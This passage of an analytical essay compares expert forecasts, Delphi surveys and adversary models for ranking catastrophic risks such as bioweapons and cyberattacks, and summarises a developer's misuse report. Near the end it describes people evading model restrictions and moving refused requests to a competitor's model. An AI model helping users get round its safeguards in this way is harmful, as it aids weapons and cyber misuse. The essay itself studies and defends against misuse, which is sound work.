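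These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the two middle ones and 5% in the highest. If $p_i$ are these expected shares, $s_i$ are the shares the expert achieved and $N$ is the number of questions, the mismatch is

$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

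The calibration score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, have a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. The table shows the scores of three imaginary experts who each answer 20 questions.

| True answers in the four intervals | Answers outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
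| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.00014 |

The third expert is badly overconfident and would have almost no influence. Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so experts cannot do well just by giving wide ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

The method depends on seed questions that resemble the real ones. An organiser could ask about last year's ransomware payments or the success rate of a laboratory procedure, but there have been too few mass-casualty biological attacks to base questions on. An expert who predicts laboratory results well may still be bad at predicting what terrorists will do.

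### The Lugar survey

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) is the best-known attempt to compare weapons this way. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, asked 132 security experts how likely four kinds of attack were over the next five and ten years, and 85 replied. These are their ten-year answers.

| Event | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
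| A nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere | 20% | 29.2% |
| A major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 20% | 32.6% |
| A major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 15% | 30.5% |
| A radiological terrorist attack affecting a major portion of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

The table ranks the four events only by likelihood. Radiological attack came first, but the events are not equally severe. A "dirty bomb" could contaminate much of a city and kill few people, while a nuclear explosion could kill hundreds of thousands. Also, only the nuclear question included attacks by governments.

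The experts disagreed so much that, for each of the four weapons, some answered 0% and others 100%. Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from Lugar's charts and found that the kind of weapon and the length of time together explained only 8% of the variation. They found that radiological estimates were significantly higher than nuclear ones, but the averages for biological and chemical attack were too close to tell apart. The chemical median was higher over five years, at 15% against 10%, but the biological median was higher over ten.

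Some of this disagreement may not affect how experts rank the threats. If a pessimist gives 60% to biology and 50% to chemistry, and an optimist gives 6% and 5%, they disagree about the level of danger but agree about the order. Lugar did not publish each person's set of answers, so nobody can check how often this happened. Many experts probably had no firm view. Nearly all the experts answered nearly every question, including those outside their specialities, and an unusual number of answers fell between 50% and 59%. Booker and colleagues suspect that many people simply wrote 50%.

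#### What happened afterwards

Booker and colleagues count no attack of any of the four kinds between the survey and their 2024 report. The count depends on the survey's wording, because Lugar asked only about chemical attacks by terrorists. A sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, but Western governments blamed the Syrian state for it.

Ten quiet years do not refute someone who put the chance of an attack at 30%. If the four risks were independent and the average answers were right, the chance of ten years without any of the attacks was

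$$0.708 \times 0.674 \times 0.695 \times 0.602 \approx 0.20.$$

A 20% chance is not remarkable, and Lugar himself warned that the risks were not independent. Twenty years without an attack would be stronger evidence, because if the average five-year answers had stayed right for four periods in a row, the chance of seeing no attack would have been only about 2%. The group therefore probably overestimated the danger. Booker and colleagues go further and think the vast majority of the experts should have answered below 10%. That is too harsh on the more moderate experts, since someone who gave a 15% chance of one kind of attack in five years would have had about an even chance of seeing none in twenty.

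The record says nothing about whether the experts had the *order* right. All four kinds of attack happened zero times, which fits any ranking.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Experts also disagree widely about the danger within biology, as Boddie, Watson and colleagues found when they surveyed opinion on how likely a biological attack was in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (2015). They wrote during a debate over restricting risky research, and pointed out that nobody could judge the security risk of such research without first estimating the threat from bioweapons.

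Ten years later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked what AI would add. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The event was a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

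| Condition | Chance of the epidemic in a year |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their models proprietary and make them resistant to attempts to bypass their filters, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The median expert thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

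These conditional answers suit a developer's question better than Lugar's did, because they separate AI's contribution from the danger that exists anyway. They also resemble the estimate in GovAI's model that two AI abilities would make an epidemic about six or seven times as likely, but the two results are not independent, because Luca Righetti wrote that model and also worked on this study. A forecast of "more than 100,000 deaths" gives only a minimum death toll, so calculating expected damages requires a further estimate.

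The experts did badly at predicting the models' progress. Most thought AI would reach the abilities in question between 2030 and 2040, and few expected it to match top virologists before 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists.

Taken literally, that result should have raised the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%. The institute could soon check whether it did. While Hong and colleagues were running their laboratory trial with novices, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. By then o3 had passed the test, yet the median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%. The panels differed, and the second survey used a broader definition of disaster that also counted damage of $1 trillion.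 Even so, people seem to give a test score more weight when they imagine it than when a model achieves it. A developer should be cautious about basing a threshold on forecasts that assume a hypothetical score.

#### Checking the forecasters against the trial

Parry and colleagues also had their panel predict the trial's result, which would be known in a few months. Relevant questions that can be answered so soon are rare in the study of catastrophes.

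| | Novices with the internet only | Novices with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The groups were small, so this order could be partly due to chance.

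Parry and colleagues then picked out the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions with known answers. This resembles Cooke's method, although it selects people by a cutoff instead of weighting them. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median forecast for the 2028 disaster was 0.18%, not far below the whole panel's 0.3%.

That difference is much smaller than the disagreement within the panel. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. The panel's answers could put biology either first or second, which readers can't tell from the 0.3% figure alone.

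Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range narrowed considerably. Some of the narrowing may reflect learning, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which can bring forecasts closer together without making them more accurate.

### A category that combines weapons and cyberattacks

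The largest recent survey is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a three-round Delphi study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in late 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The experts judged how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and how likely if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

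For AI-enabled weapons and mass harm, the average answer was 21% without new precautions and 12% with them. This category is broader than biology, so the figures alone do not support the case for biology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* cited the 12% in an article about AI leaders' fear of "a killer pathogen", noting that help with biological weapons "sits squarely inside" the category.

The study's category "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" includes malware, autonomous weapons, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whether a lone attacker or a government uses them. An expert who worried only about power grids and one who worried only about pandemics could both have answered 12%. The study's estimates therefore can't be used to rank cyberattacks against biological weapons, or either of them against chemical weapons.

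The definition of catastrophe makes the figure even harder to interpret. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. A cyberattack could meet it without killing anyone. The published definition also does not clearly require a single incident to do all the damage. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that ordinary cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so an expert who added up five years of cybercrime involving AI might reasonably have given a very high answer. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already did more damage than that every year.

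Both of the institute's panels put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or roughly 1.5% over five years. If the MIT panel agreed, most of its 21% must have come from cyberattacks, other weapons or financial losses. But it may have been much more worried about biology than the institute's panels were. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because the category combines all these harms.

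Another category in the study, "dangerous capabilities", also got 12% with precautions. It includes an AI system's ability to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, so it overlaps with the first category and the two percentages cannot be added together.

The high figures throughout the study are another reason for caution. Even with precautions, the experts gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and people answering this way may put a few points at every level out of habit. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as summaries of the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies.

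### Why experts may overrate their own field

Booker and colleagues cite two explanations from critics of the Lugar survey for why experts might overestimate threats. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggested that people who are inclined to worry about national security are the most likely to become experts in it. The journalist Carl Bialik pointed out that a bigger threat makes an expert's knowledge more valuable, and may bring prominence and funding. Experts could be biased in either way without being dishonest. People also find it easier to imagine events they think about every day, and tend to judge those events more likely.

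There is no reason to expect every field to exaggerate by the same factor, so exaggeration could change the ranking. The MIT study is especially vulnerable to this because its experts judged the likelihood of harm only for risks on which they claimed expertise. Eighty-four people claimed expertise on weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 on environmental harm. Both risks were given a 12% likelihood of harm with precautions, but the two panels were at least partly different, so the tie may mean little.

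Saeri and colleagues also asked every participant to choose three top concerns from the whole list. The category that combines weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Because everyone chose from the same list, this result avoids the problem of comparing ratings from separate panels, but it doesn't show how weapons and cyberattacks rank against each other.

Experts can also go wrong for other reasons. Virologists in Parry and colleagues' survey overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but they also greatly overestimated how many would succeed without it, predicting 30% when 6.6% did. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, rather than being alarmed about their own subject. An expert's main mistake can therefore be about what beginners can do rather than about the threat, and asking a more senior virologist would not correct it.

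Most professions correct errors of judgement through experience. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" too often finds out within weeks. People who forecast catastrophic attacks may work for a whole career without learning whether they overestimated or underestimated the risk. Cyber specialists can test their predictions against thousands of smaller attacks, but this experience helps less as the attacks they are judging get larger. Nobody has seen a cyberattack kill a million people, so a specialist who predicts ransomware losses accurately has little more practice at judging that event than a biologist has at judging an engineered pandemic.

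### Whether to ask at all

Some critics think nobody should put numbers on such events. Raymond Juzaitis, then at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told a congressional hearing that "there are too many human factors involved" for the kind of mathematical assessment in the Lugar survey. The spread of answers in each of these studies supports him.

The usual reply is that developers who refuse to ask for estimates still make a judgement. A company that chooses biology over cyber for its next deep study is relying on somebody's view of the probabilities, even if nobody wrote it down. Booker and colleagues, though they criticise Lugar, observe that the perceptions of risk behind major security policies have been "largely intuitive and, thus, of uncertain validity." A written estimate can at least be proved wrong, whereas a word like "serious" is too vague to test. The forecasters who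 expected AI to more than double novices' success learned from the trial that it had not, and many of them changed their minds about the larger risk.

This is a persuasive argument for eliciting judgements privately and recording the reasons. But when the results are published, people repeat the numbers more often than the caveats, a problem the reply does not address. Lugar wrote that his survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found 119 later documents that cited it, and only 14 explicitly criticised its methods or results. Of the 94 that quoted specific values, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied.

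A developer can avoid most of that harm by checking how much its advisers disagree before looking at the median. The ranking has some support if nearly all of them put biology first, even if their probabilities differ. If their rankings vary by field, the developer's priorities reflect whom it chose to ask.

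## Attackers who choose and adapt

Attackers can switch methods when defenders block one. So specialists who estimate the chance of each kind of attack are predicting decisions that attackers may not have made yet, and may change once they see the defences.

Suppose a group will attack using one of two methods, each certain to succeed and cause $100 million in damage. Specialists think there is a 70% chance that the group will use method A and a 30% chance that it will use method B. The government then finds a way to stop A completely. If an analyst keeps the old probabilities, expected damage falls from $100 million to $30 million. But if the group switches to B, expected damage stays at $100 million. Such *substitution* is often only partial, because the second method may take longer, cost more or do less damage, but an analyst who ignores it will still overestimate the benefit of the defence.

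### The case for modelling decisions

One of the National Research Council's main complaints about the government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment was that it modelled terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack might do. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the council's 2008 review, proposed that the department keep using event trees but also try models of "intelligent adversaries", who watch a country's preparations and choose whatever best serves their aims.

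Five members of the committee repeated the argument for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined analysts using the department's method before 11 September 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing planes. The analysts would have multiplied these by the number of deaths and dismissed the threat as insignificant.

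The analogy proves less than suggested. An event tree adds up the risk from every path, so a low figure for one target and one weapon does not make the total low. Experts who thought a particular plot improbable were also not necessarily wrong just because it later happened. The analogy works better as a warning about rankings. If a group is searching for the most destructive plan it can carry out, experts who spread probability across all possible plans will give too little weight to the worst ones.

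The committee also thought that the assessment should do more than rank biological agents. Parnell and colleagues wrote that assessing risk has no direct effect on it, and that risk falls only when somebody manages it. Officials deciding what to fund need to know what each defence would achieve after attackers have adapted to it. The committee expected its changes to make rankings more credible, but it opposed extending the 2006 method to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although a presidential directive had called for assessing them together with biological weapons.

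The critics also ranked threats. Their report called bioterrorism "arguably the most important homeland security challenge of our era" because a pandemic started by terrorists could cause far more casualties than they would expect from nuclear terrorism or chemical attacks. They based this judgement on severity, as AI developers now do, and not on any of the models they recommended.

### What the models take in and give out

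The committee's simplest proposal was to turn the department's event tree into a decision tree. Specialists would still estimate the damage from each outcome and the probabilities of events that terrorists do not control, such as the authorities detecting a plot. Wherever the terrorist has a choice, the model selects the option with the highest expected damage from that point on. The result is the attack that such a terrorist would choose and its expected damage. Analysts can then change the probabilities to reflect a new defence, solve the tree again and see whether the terrorist would switch attacks.

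The committee suggested that analysts could build separate trees for biological, chemical and radioactive threats and compare the damage each one predicts. This is close to what an AI developer needs, but the committee removed the steps for how often groups attack and whether they attack again, to make the model manageable. The trees would therefore compare the worst attack in each domain, assuming somebody attacks, but would not show how often attacks happen, which is one of the main things people disagree about when they compare cyberattacks with pandemics.

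A second proposal has three stages. The defender chooses a set of defences $d$, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack $a$, and the defender responds with the best available measures $m$. If $D_{d,a}$ is the expected damage before the response and $M_{d,a,m}$ is the damage that the response prevents, the defender's problem is

$$\min_d\;\max_a\;\min_m\;\left(D_{d,a}-M_{d,a,m}\right).$$

The model selects the defences to buy so that the attacker's best attack does the least damage. Its inputs are the possible defences, attacks and responses, the damage from each combination, and the limits on both sides' money and technology. A response is available only if the defender has already paid for it, so officials cannot hand out a vaccine that nobody stockpiled. The model does not require an estimate of the probability that a terrorist will choose each attack. The committee admitted that this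 approach is "very conservative", because the defender prepares for the worst possible attack, but thought that good managers should do so.

The committee's third proposal was a game theory model that treats the damage from each attack as uncertain and calculates the probability of each choice. At the time, the model could not be used to choose a whole set of defences, and nobody knew how long it would take to solve a problem of realistic size. The committee also recommended *red teaming*, in which people play the part of terrorists. Red teaming is a fairly cheap way to find out what defenders have overlooked, but they cannot use it directly to decide which defences to pay for.

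*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) presents a three-stage model in which the defender invests, the attacker chooses and the defender responds. Chance affects whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. The model estimates the risk under existing defences and how much each investment might reduce it. A press release about the article, Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), quotes Parnell as saying that treating attackers' decisions as random hazards "can provide a different risk ranking and may underestimate the risk."

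He and his co-authors demonstrated this with invented data, so they showed that the choice of method can change a ranking, but not that it had made the government's ranking wrong. They objected to assigning probabilities to the attacker's decisions, but still saw a role for probabilistic methods in judging attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack.

*A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) applies several methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material. It finds that judging attackers' likely choices directly is complex, especially when attackers adapt. The adversary models split that task into smaller judgements, which someone must still make, and show how the risk changes when the defender acts.

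### When attackers know more than analysts

To account for substitution, Ezell and colleagues, who supported event trees, proposed that specialists estimate the chance of each attack under existing defences, then estimate it again after a new defence is added. Their example was protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, which analysts expected to deter terrorists from trying such attacks. Because a government often cannot tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, Ezell and colleagues suggested showing officials both estimates. This would deal with the simplest kind of substitution if the specialists could give it enough time.

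Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that even perfectly calibrated specialists can go wrong, because attackers act on what they themselves know. In their main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can spend all its money on one attack and cut that attack's toll to 100,000, or split the money and cut each attack's toll to 200,000.

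B looks like the attacker's better choice, so an ordinary analysis would spend all the money defending against it. That is right if the attacker can learn very little beforehand about whether B would work. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance, and uses B if it would work (a 60% chance) and tries A otherwise. Defending only against B would then save 540,000 lives on average, while spreading the money would save 576,000. The defender's own estimates are the same in both cases, so the best defence depends on the attacker's research, which the defender may never see.

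In a more troubling example from the same article, past data mislead the defender, who sees only the totals. The attackers also know which attacks their elite members carried out.

| Past attacks (invented) | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
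| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

B is easier than A for both kinds of attacker, but A seems about four times as likely to succeed, only because elite members have carried out most of the A attacks. The defender goes by that apparent difference and strengthens the defences against A. If the new defences push everyone towards B, the success rate within each group roughly doubles.

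AI developers could misread records of past attacks. If most biological attempts came from amateurs and most serious cyberattacks from professionals, the difference in success would partly reflect who was trying. Developers could not infer from it what professionals could do if they turned to biology.

Brown and Cox also describe attackers who read the defender's ranking. If terrorists avoid the top threats because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom ones because they are unlikely to work, they will choose something in the middle, and their response to the ranking will make it wrong. If they instead choose the top threat because they assume it is the most likely to succeed, their response will make the ranking right, even if the defender drew it up at random. This could plausibly happen with AI companies, which publish the domains they track, but only if attackers care about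 the list.

Brown and Cox propose hedging. The defender works out which attack probabilities are possible, given what attackers might know, and picks the defences that do best in the worst of those cases. They would also spend more on resilience, which limits the damage whichever target an attacker picks.

Barry Ezell complained that Brown and Cox's "simple toy examples" do not show that their methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, and it refutes the claim that the standard formula always gives a useful ranking. But invented examples cannot show how often the formula misleads in practice.

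Their claim that better information for attackers can reduce the threat deserves more suspicion. They argue that an attacker who can check both plans will give up if neither would work, which happens 28% of the time in their example. But the result is fewer attacks and more deaths, because every attack that goes ahead succeeds. The chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when the attacker can learn nothing.

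An AI model might help people choose a workable plan as well as carry one out. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices could not have detected help with choosing, because the researchers assigned the tasks. A test confined to one domain would also miss a model's advice to switch to another.

### What attackers want

A model of an attacker's decisions requires an assumption about what the attacker wants. The committee assumed that terrorists try to maximise the same harm that defenders try to minimise. It cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence that al-Qaeda did this, and acknowledged that other terrorists might have different priorities. It argued that a wrong assumption would be harmless, because attackers with other aims would do less damage than the model predicted.

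That is true of the damage but leaves out the effort of preparing. A developer that always plans for the most destructive choice may spend its specialists' time on a weapon that nobody wants, while people use its models for something less destructive.

Models of this kind can also exaggerate the risk from exotic weapons. In an event tree, specialists divide the probability among several weapons, so an error about one affects only part of the total. A model that assumes attackers maximise damage assigns all the probability to the weapon with the highest score. If analysts overestimate how easily a group could start a pandemic, the model may predict that every capable group will try to start one.

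Real groups have other reasons for choosing a weapon. A movement that wants territory or popular support could lose both by releasing a disease that spreads among its own people. A group that needs a visible success soon may prefer a method it already knows. Past attackers may therefore have preferred familiar weapons because of their aims, their lack of skill, or both.

The few well-known cases support both explanations. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale. It tried biological weapons without success before it used a chemical one in Tokyo. Its failure with biological weapons fits the view that practical difficulty has held biological attackers back. The case also shows that a group may pursue several weapons and use whichever one works.

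Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed difficult chemical work to build a bomb. They use his case to challenge the belief that a lack of practical laboratory skill will stop people from making biological weapons. The case is good evidence that a determined individual can learn a demanding technical process. It is weaker evidence that such a person would choose a pathogen, since this man chose an explosive.

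Some modellers no longer assume that attackers calculate so carefully. In *Defender‐Attacker Decision Tree Analysis to Combat Terrorism* (2016), defenders act rationally but attackers do not necessarily maximise their expected gains. This is more realistic, but analysts then need another account of how attackers decide, and they have little evidence to build one from.

### The misuse that one developer has caught

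AI companies can see some of what people try to do with their models, a kind of evidence that the modellers of 2008 lacked. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven areas.

| Area | People involved | What they wanted from the models |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Suspected state groups, criminals, political activists | Help breaking into organisations and stealing data |
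| Influence operations | State propaganda bodies, including Russian state media | Propaganda disguised as independent reporting |
| Surveillance | State security bodies and contractors | Monitoring of dissidents and software for mass surveillance |
| Scams and fraud | Financially motivated operators, including a dating-app company | Invented characters who passed as real people |
| Biological misuse | Working scientists, in five cases | Help with research that could serve medicine or weapons |
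| Conventional weapons | Six cases: three in China, two in Russia, one in Yemen | Weapons software, intelligence and procurement |
| Distillation | Seven AI labs based in China | Answers for training their own models |

The five biological cases are ambiguous. Anthropic takes them as a sign that researchers linked to certain governments want its models for work with dangerous uses, and will evade its restrictions to get them. But it does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. When the company examined 30 days of activity connected with such institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* nevertheless called the biological cases the most worrying in the report.

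The intent was clearer in several conventional weapons cases. A group in Yemen, which the newspaper identifies from context as the Houthi militia, worked on guided weapons and test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Across the weapons development cases, the users already had expertise and equipment, and they used the model for work they would otherwise have given to software engineers.

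#### Why the cases are a poor sample

Developers should not rank domains by counting these cases, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found and says they "aren't typical misuse". The cases come only from Anthropic's products, so they leave out people who used another company's model or ran one on their own computers, as well as anyone who hid their misuse well enough to avoid detection. Anthropic warns that skilled people can make dangerous biological work look like legitimate research, while someone who announces a plan to cause harm is probably not very sophisticated.

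Anthropic's rules affect what it finds. Many of the people in the weapons and biology cases were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services, which gave it another reason to investigate or ban them. Similar work in a permitted country might have attracted less attention. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, which also have its strongest safeguards.

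The lack of a separate area for chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons could mean that people didn't ask for such help, that filters stopped them before there was much to investigate, or that the company was looking harder elsewhere.

#### Whether neglected domains attract misuse

The report does show that serious misuse can appear outside the domains developers have prioritised. None of the four leading developers' policies has a threshold for conventional weapons, yet Anthropic found people using its models to develop them. It responded with new filters for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It also built tests of how well models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer weapons such as drones. It found that models were steadily improving at both in simulation. Anthropic explains that most modern conflict involves conventional weapons, and that improving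 them has usually required experts.

Here a developer changed what it tested because of recorded misuse, after no ranking of catastrophic risks had led it to do so. The users seem to have pursued projects they already had. None of the eleven biological and conventional weapons cases describes someone switching from one kind of weapon to another after meeting a safeguard, so we can't conclude that neglect of this domain drew people into it.

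Anthropic did observe users substituting one model for another. In one biological case, users sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. In another, the filters on Anthropic's better models limited a researcher to some of its weakest, and the company estimates that the researcher got far less help as a result. A safeguard can therefore still be useful when users switch models, provided that the alternative is worse. But to know how much harm its filters prevent, a developer has to consider what blocked users can get elsewhere, including from its own older models.

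#### Lone actors, groups or states

The type of attacker that tests should assume seems to differ by domain. Anthropic reports that an activist, several criminals and a state spy each ran cyber campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Cyber tests that assume a sophisticated team would therefore miss much of the new danger, which comes from individuals who can now run such campaigns without a team.

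The weapons cases show nearly the opposite. Most of the people in them already had technical knowledge, and some had laboratories, hardware or links to a government. None of the five published cases involves a novice working alone, the kind of attacker many biological tests focus on. This gives some support to Hersman and Nelson's complaint that developers worry too much about lone attackers. The support is limited because Anthropic's biological filter is designed to stop novices who ask plainly for help with a known weapon, and those novices may leave too little evidence for a case study.

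States and lone attackers also differ in what they are likely to do with a model's help. A government may develop a weapon and never use it, whereas someone who sets out alone to commit mass murder intends to act. A model could therefore give state laboratories much more technical help than it gives a few individuals, yet add more expected deaths by helping the individuals. Developers can learn from records of misuse who is asking for help, but they need threat models to judge what those people would do with it.
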